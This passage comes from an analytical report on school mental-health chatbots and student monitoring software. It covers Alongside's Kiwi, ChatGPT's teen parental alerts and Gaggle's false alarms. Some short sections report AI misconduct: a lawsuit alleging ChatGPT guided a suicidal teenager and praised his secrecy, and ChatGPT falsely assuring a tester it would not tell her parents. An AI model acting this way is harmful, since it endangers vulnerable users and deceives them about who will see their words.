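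Students who began with high distress improved more. Their results look like support for the 76% figure, but the same data suggest another explanation. The paper gives three-month averages for all 85 students who answered the distress questions and for the 42 who started high, so the averages for the other 43 follow by subtraction:

(85 × 14.67 − 42 × 20.95) / 43 ≈ 8.5 at the start, and (85 × 14.05 − 42 × 17.71) / 43 ≈ 10.5 after three months.

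| Distress at the start | Students | Average at the start | Average after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 42 | 20.95 | 17.71 |
| Lower | 43 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Everyone | 85 | 14.67 | 14.05 |

The distressed students got better and the others got slightly worse, a pattern that regression to the mean would produce. People's moods vary, so a group chosen for feeling terrible on one day will usually feel somewhat better on another, with or without help, and a group chosen for feeling fine will tend to feel worse. Exams may also have made students more distressed at three months. The one-month data do not show the same rise in distress among the less distressed students, but they cover only 43 students in total. Over three months, ten students improved by a clinically significant amount and nine got worse by as much.

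The 76% figure has the same problem, but worse, because a student is usually labelled "high-risk" at one of their worst moments of the year. Suppose 100 students report suicidal thoughts in January and 76 report none in April. If 60 would have recovered without the app, it helped 16, but if 80 would have recovered without it, it did harm. Only a control group of similar students without the app can show which is closer to the truth. Students who still felt suicidal may also have been less likely to answer the second survey, which would inflate the figure.

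Even a real improvement might not be due to Kiwi, because alerts bring in counsellors and parents, who may be responsible for most of it. To test the app fairly, researchers could give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of schools and to the rest a year later, and keep counselling available in all of them throughout.

One study, the *Alongside ESSA Level II Study (2024-25)*, does have a comparison group. It found that users of the app attended 94% of school days and non-users 92%, a difference of about one day in 86. Attendance is a poor guide to suicide risk, and students who are in school more often may have more chances to use the app.

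Ryan McBain, a health researcher at RAND, told KQED he thinks products marketed to millions of children through schools should meet a minimum standard in "actual rigorous trials". He fears that companies are lowering standards in a rush to be first. He objects less to a chatbot that gathers information before a student sees a counsellor, much as a waiting-room tablet does for a doctor. Kiwi does something close to this once it detects a crisis. The tests of its alerts therefore support that part of the product better than the published outcomes support the coaching.

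### Staff who answer at night

Alongside requires its partner schools to assign people to receive alerts at all hours, including during holidays. Boulware worried at first about what would happen if a student was struggling at three in the morning while she was asleep. She hoped that some adult would see the alert quickly. Until an adult does, the student has only Kiwi, a safety plan and a number to call.

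Fredericksburg's schools open the chat only from 7.30 am to 4 pm. Nine people at each school receive every alert, and somebody has reached the student in person in under 15 minutes. The response is excellent, but it covers only hours when adults are already nearby. Sonar reports that 77% of its users write late at night or early in the morning, when Fredericksburg's chat is closed.

Schools can also pay another company to respond overnight. Gaggle, which sells monitoring software, will notify local authorities of imminent threats outside school hours, though this may send police to a student whom no counsellor has spoken to. TimelyCare has a crisis line with clinicians on duty day and night, who could take over any Alongside alert that no school employee has acknowledged within, say, ten minutes. A clinician could then talk to the student before deciding whether to call a parent or the police.

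### Whether human review can keep up

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told KQED that a system like Alongside's is hard to expand because more students need more human review. His concern applies most directly to the weakest part of the design, where the company's own clinicians check the chats of students who deny being at risk. If use doubles, so does that work, and a team that falls behind will break its 24-hour promise.

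The company can add schools without sending any counsellor more alerts, because each school has its own counsellors. But a counsellor's workload rises when more students at their school use the app, or when the school surveys everyone. At one school in the Northwestern study, more than 36% of students screened positive for thoughts of self-harm. The number overwhelmed the counselling staff, and the research team became hesitant to press for follow-up surveys.

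American school counsellors have an average of 385 students each. If 36% of those students screened positive, a counsellor would have about 139 to see. Half an hour with each would take nearly 70 hours, or almost two working weeks of doing nothing else. Some students would be in danger that day and others would be remembering a bad month last year, so the counsellor would need reliable risk labels to decide whom to see first. Common Sense Media found a fault in those labels. False alarms, which are a larger problem in software that monitors everything students write, would lengthen the queue.

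## ChatGPT's teen accounts: company review before a parent or the police are told

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that spring, sued OpenAI. Their lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT gave him guidance on ending his life. *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm* (Jackson, 2025) reports a further allegation that Raine told the chatbot that only it knew about his suicide attempts, and that it thanked him for his trust.

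According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, ChatGPT at the time referred suicidal users to crisis lines, and OpenAI did not report self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. A week after the lawsuit, the company promised that parents would soon be able to link their accounts to their teenagers' and be notified if the system detected acute distress. OpenAI said it was already working on how its models respond to distress, so the lawsuit may not have been the only reason for the alerts.

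Many students use general chatbots like ChatGPT for homework. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 54% of American teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. A school that provides Khanmigo can decide who receives some of its alerts, but a student's personal ChatGPT account has no teacher or counsellor connected to it, so OpenAI decides whether to tell anyone about a disclosure.

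### From a flagged message to a parent's phone

Suppose a fifteen-year-old is revising chemistry with ChatGPT and types "i cant do this anymore, i want to die". In the system OpenAI launched in September 2025, software flags the exchange and passes it to specially trained staff. If they see signs of acute distress, they may notify a parent whose account is linked to the student's by email, text message or push notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI acknowledged that the system would sometimes raise false alarms, but thought this better than staying silent.

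The Alongside chatbot alerts the school as soon as the student confirms the danger. Under OpenAI's design, a person reviews the case before the family is alerted, which should reduce false alarms but delays the alert.

Parents learn very little from an alert. The controls don't let them read their children's chats, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. An alert may include part of a conversation, but the two alert emails quoted in *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment Common Sense Media published in October 2026, gave only the child's name and the general concern, such as suicide or self-harm. Because neither email gave the time of the conversation, a parent who opens one at breakfast can't tell whether the child wrote the message ten minutes ago or the previous afternoon. Adding the time would help the parent decide what to do and would reveal almost nothing private.

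OpenAI may also contact emergency services. The Decoder described the 2025 system as alerting parents or, if necessary, emergency services, a change from the policy Axios had reported a few weeks earlier. OpenAI doesn't mention staff review or emergency services in its two main 2026 announcements about teenagers, so families can't learn from them what would prompt OpenAI to call emergency services, or whether it would do so if a parent didn't respond.

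Parents don't receive alerts unless their account is linked to the teenager's. Either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation, but the teenager has to agree to the link and can remove it later. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, point out that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't use them. They ask how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one.

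### What changed in 2026

In July, OpenAI began telling parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violent threats or acts of violence, a change it announced in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026).

A larger change came on 18 August with ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features inside ordinary ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), these apply automatically to users who give their age as 13 to 17 and to those the system estimates are under 18. The company also promised alerts about eating disorders, which Alongside had struggled to detect, and launched them on 10 September.

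The age estimate matters because a student registered as an adult may not get the teen protections. Common Sense Media's testers sent about 1,000 messages over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They wrote about middle-school homework and puberty, and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts into the teen version. OpenAI could at least treat a clear statement of age as a reason to check.

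### An hour of explicit messages and no alert

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had been testing ChatGPT in July and early August, so it could repeat many of its tests after the launch. Tom Siegel, the institute's executive director, led the team, according to KQED's *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards*.

Researchers tested when ChatGPT would alert a parent. They created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account before the conversation began. Testers played four invented teenagers: Amara, 14, who was suicidal; Priya, 13, who was harming herself; and Vivian, 17, and Elise, 16, who had eating disorders. Each character had conversations of several fixed lengths, from under five minutes to 45 minutes, and two also had hour-long conversations. No parent account received an alert, although the disclosures were explicit from the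 first few exchanges.

Alerts did arrive during the institute's broader tests, which used hundreds of prompts about mental health. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a helpline or a referral to a professional.

| Test | Linked accounts | What testers sent | Alerts | When they arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the teen version | One paid account, age 13 | 990 prompts, of which 541 warranted a crisis resource | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
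| After the launch | One paid account, age 13 | 450 prompts, of which 251 warranted a crisis resource | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the subject |
| Search for the trigger | More than a dozen new free accounts | Conversations lasting up to an hour | 0 | None arrived |

The headline figure of two alerts for 450 prompts makes the system look worse than it was. All the prompts came from one account, and a parent does not need 251 emails. One quick alert for each crisis might be enough, and the two alerts after the launch were reasonably fast. But OpenAI did not repeat either alert as the conversations about suicide and eating disorders continued, so a parent who missed the first email got no reminder.

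The new accounts are more worrying because, Common Sense Media concludes, alerts seem to depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a single disclosure is. If so, a student who has used ChatGPT only for homework for months and then writes that she wants to die may be no better protected than one who joined that day.

Waiting for repeated signs can be reasonable because it reduces false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000. In a chat of 20 harmless messages, the chance of at least one false flag is about 2% (1 − 0.999²⁰). If the system waits for three flags, the chance falls to roughly one in 900,000, provided the errors are independent. They often won't be, since an essay about suicide could produce several false flags. Still, this caution can't explain the silence in the test, because the testers kept making explicit disclosures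 for up to an hour.

The evidence that an account's history affects alerts is also weaker than it looks. All four alerts came from paid accounts, while all the accounts used in the search for the trigger were free. Nothing suggests that OpenAI reserves alerts for paying customers, but the test can't separate the effect of a subscription from the effect of history. In addition, the first alert after the launch came on 28 August, three days after that round of testing began, so the account had only a few days of history unless testers had used it before.

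Parents who receive no alert also can't tell which step failed. The software may not have flagged the messages, or a reviewer may have read them and decided against an alert. OpenAI gave a third explanation, that the accounts had not finished linking.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told reporters that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company says that most of the tests may have finished before the parental controls were active. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), a spokesperson says that linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take several hours because OpenAI checks the parent's identity, and asks what would happen if it connected a teenager to the wrong parent or to "a bad actor". The company has committed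 to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked.

The identity checks are sensible, because a stranger who received alerts about a suicidal child would know when that child was vulnerable. But the alerts don't work until roughly three hours after a parent sets up the link, and parents are especially likely to set it up when they are already worried. A mother who does so at 8 pm because her son seems withdrawn may go to bed believing that her phone will wake her, when the alerts won't work until about 11 pm. OpenAI told Common Sense Media about the wait only while reviewing a draft of the assessment, and then updated its help page. It could also show parents a notice in the app until the alerts are working.

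Common Sense Media reviewed its records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its findings, but it doesn't say how many accounts were in each group or whether the three hours had passed before testers started typing.

The calculation that put an upper limit on Rori's disclosures also works here. If ten accounts had active links and none produced an alert, the true chance of an alert in such a conversation is probably below 26%, because (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ is about 5%. If only two had active links, the chance could be as high as 78%. The test would be strong evidence against the alert system in the first case but would show very little in the second. Common Sense Media could settle the matter by publishing the linking times, or by repeating the test on accounts linked a day earlier.

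The three-hour wait OpenAI cites could explain the alert that came three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure in the summer, if testers had only just linked that account. It can't explain the alert that took three days.

OpenAI has far better data than any outside tester. On 7 October, the day the assessment came out, it released its first report on teen use. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day, that fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours straight, and that nearly half of those shown a break reminder stopped or paused within five minutes. It gives no figures on alerts. According to Common Sense Media, OpenAI has published no safety data on individual features that would let parents or schools check its claims.

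OpenAI could publish how many accounts are linked, how many alerts it sends and how long an alert typically takes to follow a message, without exposing any child. Estimating how many disclosures are missed would mean reading unflagged conversations, as with Rori, and that raises harder privacy questions.

Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", and wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off the chatbot until independent tests show that the protections work. The group reached this judgment even though its funding from OpenAI, reported by ABC News, could have made it too lenient.

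### What the student reads in the meantime

If no alert goes out, the student has only ChatGPT's reply. Common Sense Media's clinical reviewers said much of what the teen version wrote was sound, and some of it was better than before. Across 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, 94% of replies encouraged the student to involve a trusted adult, up from 87% before the launch.

Other parts of the replies got worse. The share that named a crisis line fell from 33% to 23% overall, from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression. Before the launch, nearly all the replies to these prompts contained a question, usually to check whether the student was safe. Afterwards, only 13% did. The chemistry student might therefore get a kind reply that tells her to talk to an adult but doesn't ask whether she has already hurt herself. Her answer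 to that question could also have helped OpenAI's reviewer decide how urgent the case was.

OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused these changes, though the effect on a student in a crisis is the same either way.

ChatGPT also interrupted sensitive conversations with routine requests for feedback. During a simulated conversation about psychosis, it asked the tester which of two replies she preferred. An hour into one about disordered eating, it asked for an App Store rating. These requests should be easy to remove, since the company already has software meant to recognise such conversations.

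A more serious fault is that ChatGPT can give students false assurances about privacy. In September, it told a tester on a linked account for a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, even though the alerts were switched on. The model that writes the replies probably has no information about the separate alert system. A student who believes that promise and then learns that her mother received an alert will feel deceived, and may not confide in the chatbot or her mother again. Kiwi, by contrast, tells students what the counsellor will see.

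The welcome screen about wellbeing is no clearer. It tells teenagers that ChatGPT "takes extra care with sensitive topics" and may remind them to take a break. It should also tell students with linked accounts that a parent may hear about conversations involving suicide, self-harm, violence or eating disorders.

### Threats against other people

The message about stabbing Marcus at the bus stop would be handled differently. Under the July policy, if OpenAI deactivates the student's account over the threat, it notifies the linked parent, who can talk to the child, lock up the knives and ring the school. OpenAI consulted Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence. Its founder, Vidhya Ramalingam, calls the notice a critical first step towards early intervention, but only one of many measures needed.

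But this parent is the wrong person to rely on for Marcus's safety. She may refuse to believe her son meant it, or may keep quiet because she fears he will be arrested. If nobody has linked an account, no notice goes out under the policy. OpenAI's July post doesn't mention telling the police, the school or the person under threat, and it gives no time limit for notifying the parent.

Telling the police about every violent remark could get students arrested over jokes, so a workable rule would require a credible threat with some sign of a target or a plan. The threat against Marcus has both, so OpenAI should contact someone who can protect him, whatever it tells the other student's parent. It would also have to find out where the students live, because a personal account doesn't list a school.

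### When the parent is the danger

The four invented teenagers show how hard it is to choose who should be alerted. One of them, Amara, lives with an abusive father, and her mother is dead. Writing as Amara, the testers warned that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Common Sense Media counted the missing alert as a failure, which is fair as a test of OpenAI's promise. But if a real girl in her position had linked her account to her father's, a working alert would have gone to him.

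Telling no one would also have been dangerous, because Amara was asking for help to plan her suicide. A human reviewer could be most useful here, because someone who read the whole conversation would see both the suicide risk and the abuse, and could look for another adult or call emergency services. OpenAI limits what its alerts reveal, so her father might not learn what she had written about him, but he could still demand to see her phone.

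OpenAI could make the reviewer's choice easier by asking each teenager to name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, when the accounts are linked. Axios reported in 2025 that the company was working on letting users add trusted contacts. A reviewer could then contact that adult when a student's messages suggest that home is unsafe.

Abuse without any sign of suicide gets less attention. OpenAI has announced parental alerts for suicide and self-harm, violence, and eating disorders. A student who writes that her coach keeps asking for naked pictures fits none of these categories. Her parents may be the right people to tell, but they may not be if her stepfather is the one asking. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT handled conversations about dangerous people fairly well. It reliably suggested a trusted adult when testers described a stranger online or an aggressive brother,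 though a student would still have to tell that adult herself.

Teenagers can also remove the link, but in the 2026 version the parent still receives a notice, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. The notice is useful for most families because the parent can ask what is wrong. But a student who is afraid of her father may worry that unlinking would make him suspicious, so she may keep the link and stop telling the chatbot anything important.

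Some students will stop confiding in ChatGPT however carefully OpenAI designs its alerts. That is a loss for any who were honest only with the chatbot. But the Raine lawsuit alleges that Adam Raine did confide in ChatGPT and that no adult came to help him as a result. For a student at risk of suicide, alerting a parent is the better default, provided that a reviewer first checks for signs of danger at home and has another adult to call.

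## School monitoring software in Lawrence, Kansas, and an arrest in Tennessee

Chatbot companies publish very little about how often their alerts are wrong, but American school districts are public bodies, so reporters can request their records. Thousands of these districts use software that scans what students write on school accounts and devices. It looks for the same disclosures as a tutoring chatbot's filter and alerts the same counsellors and principals, so the districts' records give some idea of how many false alarms a school with a chatbot should expect.

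*‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes how one such program, Gaggle, works. It scans what students type or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and on their own devices whenever they log in to a school account. When its algorithm detects a possible sign of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to a reviewer at the company, who alerts the school if the problem might be serious. If a student seems to be in imminent danger, Gaggle phones school officials. In rare cases when nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student. In early 2025, about 1,500 districts used Gaggle to monitor some 6 million students.

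The comparison with chatbots is imperfect. A student who writes to a chatbot tutor knows that a program will read the message, whereas monitoring software also reads drafts, diaries and chats between friends. It also doesn't reply, so a student who types "i want to die" into a school document sees no response. But the two kinds of software overlap, and the records one district released included students' role-play with AI chatbots.

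### Four alerts a day in Lawrence

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, began using Gaggle in November 2023. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports an Associated Press analysis of the district's records. Over ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, or about four a day. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, so precision was a little over a third. Gaggle's reviewers are supposed to remove false alarms before alerting a school, so the software alone was probably less precise.

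More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework, which is a concern for tutoring companies because their chatbots mostly process homework. Natasha Torkzaban, who graduated in 2024, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

In another case, Gaggle flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity, and the school called students to the principal's office. The pictures had already disappeared from the students' Google Drives. Some students had copies on their own devices and could show that it was a false alarm, but a student without a backup would have had no way to prove it. A chatbot that blocks a message should keep the text so that a student can use it to show a false alarm.

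District officials said they later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms. They also said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, but they didn't explain how they decided that a threat was imminent. Anne Costello, a school board member, described the software's intrusion as a trade for the greater good. If the software helped adults reach a few dozen students in real danger in time, that would be a strong argument for it.

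### The students' lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025. They argue that scanning everyone's files without suspicion violates their constitutional rights to free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025), they want damages and a court order permanently barring the district from using Gaggle.

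The students allege that when they used school accounts to ask for help, particularly with their mental health, Gaggle often intercepted the messages before they reached a teacher, counsellor or parent. If so, software that the district bought to get help to students sometimes delayed it, as would a chatbot that blocked a disclosure without alerting anyone. The district denies violating the students' free speech rights and, the Lawrence Journal-World reports, argues that the material Gaggle flagged was not protected speech.

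The district replaced Gaggle with another monitoring product, ManagedMethods, in 2025. The Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software* says the district uses ManagedMethods to scan Google Docs, Gmail and Drive for self-harm concerns, violent or threatening content, and lewd images. The school board didn't vote on the change. The district says it needs such software to comply with laws including the Children's Internet Protection Act.

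Student journalists then requested records about the switch, and the district asked for almost $13,000 to process them. In April 2026, federal judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that the district had broken the state's open records law. She also narrowed the main case by removing the principal and assistant principal as defendants and dismissing the graduates' requests for an order to stop the monitoring, since it no longer affects them (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*, 2026).

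In July, Vratil ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 towards the students' legal costs in the records dispute. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that a jury trial is scheduled for January 2027, so no court has yet decided whether the monitoring itself was lawful.

### One student in ten in Vancouver

Vancouver Public Schools, in Washington state, also uses Gaggle. Between October 2023 and October 2024, the software issued alerts about nearly 2,200 of the district's students, about 10% of enrolment. At the district's arts school, it issued alerts about roughly one in four students. One student there, Bryn Foster, had to see the principal after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene. Arts students probably write more stories like this than other students do, which would explain at least part of the difference.

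Reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked what kinds of writing Gaggle flagged, and the district sent them links to screenshots without realising that the screenshots weren't password-protected. Anyone with the links could read almost 3,500 documents about suicide attempts, eating disorders and trouble at home, with students' names included.

The district apologised but said it still needed Gaggle to protect students. Gaggle changed its system so that after 72 hours only people logged in to a Gaggle account can see a screenshot. The company says the links have to work without a login until then because emergency contacts often read alerts on their phones late at night and need to respond quickly. Speed does matter, but a phone can stay logged in to an account, so requiring a login need not delay the response. Any tutoring company that emails a link to a student's transcript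 also has to decide whether to require a login.

A Vancouver counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that three or four Gaggle alerts arrive each month, and that the district contacts parents immediately about half the time. A counsellor using Alongside received 19 severe alerts in three years. The Vancouver counsellor would receive that many alerts in about six months, but Gaggle's include milder ones. The Vancouver counsellor considers Gaggle good at catching suicide and self-harm, but said students find a workaround once they know it is flagging them.

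Some students use the monitoring deliberately. In Highline, a district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages knowing that staff would see them through Gaggle. Susan Enfield, the former superintendent, said the student was asking for help. A student could use a tutoring chatbot in the same way, but only if the school had explained who receives the alerts.

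### Why rare disclosures produce so many false alarms

Even a very accurate system will produce mostly false alarms if real disclosures are rare enough, so a precision of one-third does not necessarily mean that a system works poorly. Suppose students in a district write 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are real disclosures. A system with a sensitivity of 90% flags 90 of those 100. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless messages.

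True alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90

False alarms: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Precision: 90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

Eleven out of every twelve alerts are false, even though the system is right about 99.9% of harmless messages. Harmless messages outnumber real disclosures by nearly 10,000 to one, so an error rate of 0.1% still produces far more false alerts than true ones. If a counsellor spent ten minutes on each alert, the 1,090 alerts would take about 180 hours.

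Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% leaves about 100 false alarms. Precision rises to 90/190, or about 47%, and the work falls to about 32 hours. A tutoring company might reduce the false-positive rate this far by giving its classifier more context, as MagicSchool does, or by paying people to check flagged messages first. Raising the threshold is cheapest, but it usually lowers sensitivity too. The last row of the table assumes sensitivity falls to 60%.

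| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | True alerts | False alarms | Precision | Missed disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 60% | 60 | 100 | 38% | 40 |

A school that looked only at its alerts would think the third system was far better than the first, even though the third system misses four times as many students in trouble.

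In this invented district, a precision of one-third would mean 180 false alarms for the 90 true alerts, or fewer than two for every 10,000 harmless messages. Lawrence's record could therefore have come from software that correctly classified nearly everything it scanned. The alert figures aren't enough to tell whether it did, because they don't include how many messages students wrote or how many were real disclosures.

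### What the Lawrence figures can't show

Precision also doesn't account for disclosures that the software misses, because it is calculated only from alerts. The next table shows two invented districts whose alert records match each other and roughly resemble Lawrence's.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Alerts that were real | 400 | 400 |
| Precision | 33% | 33% |
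| Real disclosures students made | 440 | 4,000 |
| Missed disclosures | 40 | 3,600 |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 10% |

District A's software catches nearly everyone and District B's catches almost nobody. An auditor with only the alerts could not tell them apart.

Reading a random sample of unflagged messages could in principle reveal missed disclosures, but is hardly practical at this scale. In the district with 1,000,000 messages and 90% sensitivity, the ten missed disclosures would be spread among about 999,000 unflagged messages, so a reader would have to go through an average of roughly 100,000 messages, most of them private, to find each one.

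A school could instead start with students whose trouble it learned about from someone else, such as a friend, a parent or a hospital. With the family's permission, staff could check whether the student had written anything on a school account that the software should have flagged. This check would leave out students whose trouble nobody discovered, but it would give the school some missed disclosures to learn from. Chatbot companies could work with schools to do the same.

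School officials told Bryan and Lurye that they don't track how well the technology works, though they believe it has saved lives.

The count of false alarms may be too high. When a principal questions a student about a suicidal message, the student may deny that it was serious, and officials might then record a real disclosure as a nonissue. Some false alarms also do good. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at a Vancouver high school, said alerts let her meet students she might not have met before.

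### An arrest over a joke

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through an account tied to her school email. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When one asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's."

Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over. Her mother, Lesley Mathis, said officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. Her parents allege in their lawsuit that they couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, required her to have a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

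Mathis called the comment wrong and stupid but said the context showed that it wasn't a threat. Taken alone, the sentence has a target and a day, so a moderation classifier might reasonably flag it, but the teasing that explained it came earlier in the chat. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, said the software hadn't been used as intended and that he wished the school system had treated the incident as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment".

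Patterson has a point, but Tennessee law gave school staff little room for such a moment. Anyone who knew of a threat of mass violence at a school had to report it immediately to the police and the school. Knowingly failing to do so was a misdemeanour, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute, current in January 2024. The law made no exception for jokes. It applied to "any person", so it could have covered a company reviewer who read a flagged chat as well as a principal.

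Under such a law, false alarms about threats become police matters. OpenAI may contact emergency services about ChatGPT users, so a chatbot could also lead to a police response. Monitoring software speeds up the response. A student reporter at a school in West Palm Beach, Florida, learned that two students had typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. Another monitoring program, Lightspeed Alert, had already detected it, and "they were taken away like five minutes later", she said. An adult should reach a suicidal student that fast. But if a student may have been joking, taking a few more minutes to read the conversation could prevent an arrest.

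The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 882* (2024) required schools to assess a student's threat before expelling anyone for it, and district heads to report threats assessed as valid. But it left in place the older duty to report every threat of mass violence. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2198* (2024) made such a threat a felony from July that year, except for people with an intellectual disability. ProPublica found that police had charged at least 519 students in the last school year before that change, up from 442.

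In one case that did not involve software, a boy who is autistic and has an intellectual disability told a teacher that his backpack would blow up if anyone touched it. Police found only a stuffed rabbit inside, but they still charged him.

Since 1 July 2026, people in Tennessee have had to report a threat only if it is credible. The Tennessee Department of Education's *2026 Legislative Report* (2026) describes a credible threat as one that would make somebody reasonably expect an act of mass violence. If the new rule had applied in 2023, staff at Fairview could have read the whole chat, decided that the girl wasn't planning to kill anyone, and phoned her mother. The rule is only a partial fix because, as ProPublica points out, police still don't have to consider whether a threat is credible before they arrest or charge a child.

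Her parents sued the school system. A judge has allowed a suit by several families against the same district, Williamson County Schools, to go ahead, finding that they had a "plausible claim". The school board disputes the families' account.

### Finding out whether a student poses a threat

In behavioural threat assessment, a school team finds out whether a student who made a threat actually poses one. Many students say violent things without meaning to hurt anybody, while a student who is planning an attack can say very little. ProPublica traces the method to the US Secret Service, which developed it to protect public officials. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, researchers at the University of Virginia led by the psychologist Dewey Cornell adapted it for schools.

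The team starts by interviewing everyone involved and judging the risk of serious injury. Cornell's research found that most cases involved no threat, or no serious one. If the threat is serious, the team warns the intended victims, takes precautions to protect them and tries to resolve the underlying conflict. It should refer the student to any mental health services they need, even if the threat turns out to be minor. The process reserves police involvement and harsh punishment for the most serious cases.

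In the Fairview girl's case, a team could have read the earlier messages, talked to her and her friends, and probably finished the same morning. It could also have dealt with the teasing and with how her remark sounded to any Mexican American classmates. After the threat to stab Marcus at the bus stop, the team should immediately warn his family and keep the two students apart, then continue its interviews. If a chatbot raised the alert, the team would need the whole conversation quickly.

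Threat assessment has had encouraging results. In 2013, Virginia became the first state to require threat assessment teams in public schools. By 2018, nearly 80% of its schools had reported at least one case, and about three-quarters of cases led to a referral for counselling, mental health treatment or a psychological assessment. Most students were not expelled, sent to an alternative school, put in detention or hospitalised. In a three-year study of Florida schools published in 2024, about a third of cases led to a referral for mental health services and 2% to expulsion.

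These figures measure how schools treat students who make threats, not whether the assessments prevented attacks. Attacks are so rare that a study of one or two states could hardly detect a change. Cornell also helped design the process he studies. The case for threat assessment over automatic punishment is still fairly strong, because an American Psychological Association review found no research showing that zero-tolerance policies make schools safer.

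Schools also carry out the process badly. A Texas Observer investigation found that the vast majority of Texas districts had not implemented it properly, and that few gave students the support state law required. Cornell compares adopting the process in a school with one counsellor for every thousand students to "putting new tires on a car with a busted engine". Tennessee requires schools to include law enforcement in an assessment but makes mental health professionals optional, even though the method is meant to get students help.

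### Who checks the alerts

O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) searched two databases of school purchases and products for companies that monitor students online, and found 14. Two coders examined each company's website. Ten companies (71%) said they used AI to flag students' activity, but only six (43%) reported having a team of people to review what the software flagged. Twelve said they monitored students around the clock outside school.

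The study relied on companies' websites, so it may have missed reviewers that some companies don't advertise. If a company has no reviewers, the school's own staff have to sort every alert. Lawrence bought a product with human reviewers and still dismissed almost two-thirds of the alerts it received. A school buying a tutoring chatbot should therefore ask whether a person checks the alerts before they reach the school, and at what hours.

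Two of the 14 companies said their own staff would respond to a crisis and could decide to call the police.

### Whether the alerts prevent harm

No independent research has shown that monitoring measurably reduces suicide or violence among students. Bryan and Lurye cite a 2023 RAND study that found "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the study, told them that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough mental health counsellors.

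Vancouver agreed to pay $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, about the cost of one extra counsellor. One more counsellor among roughly 22,000 students would miss most of what they write at night, but the software can't follow up with a student in person. A district with too few counsellors to handle its present alerts would probably gain more from hiring another counsellor.

Alerts also can't help if adults ignore what they learn. Owasso Public Schools in Oklahoma received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in the 2023–24 school year, including 168 for harassment. In 2024, a nonbinary student at its high school died by suicide after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment, a failure that better detection wouldn't have fixed.

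In Polk County, Florida, officers said nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. These were about one for every seven alerts, and took place under a state law that allows authorities to have people at risk examined against their will. Some of the examinations may have saved lives, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic. The figures don't show how many of the hospitalisations were needed or how the children were a year later, which a school would need to know to judge whether its alerts do more good than harm.

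### Students who bear more of the cost

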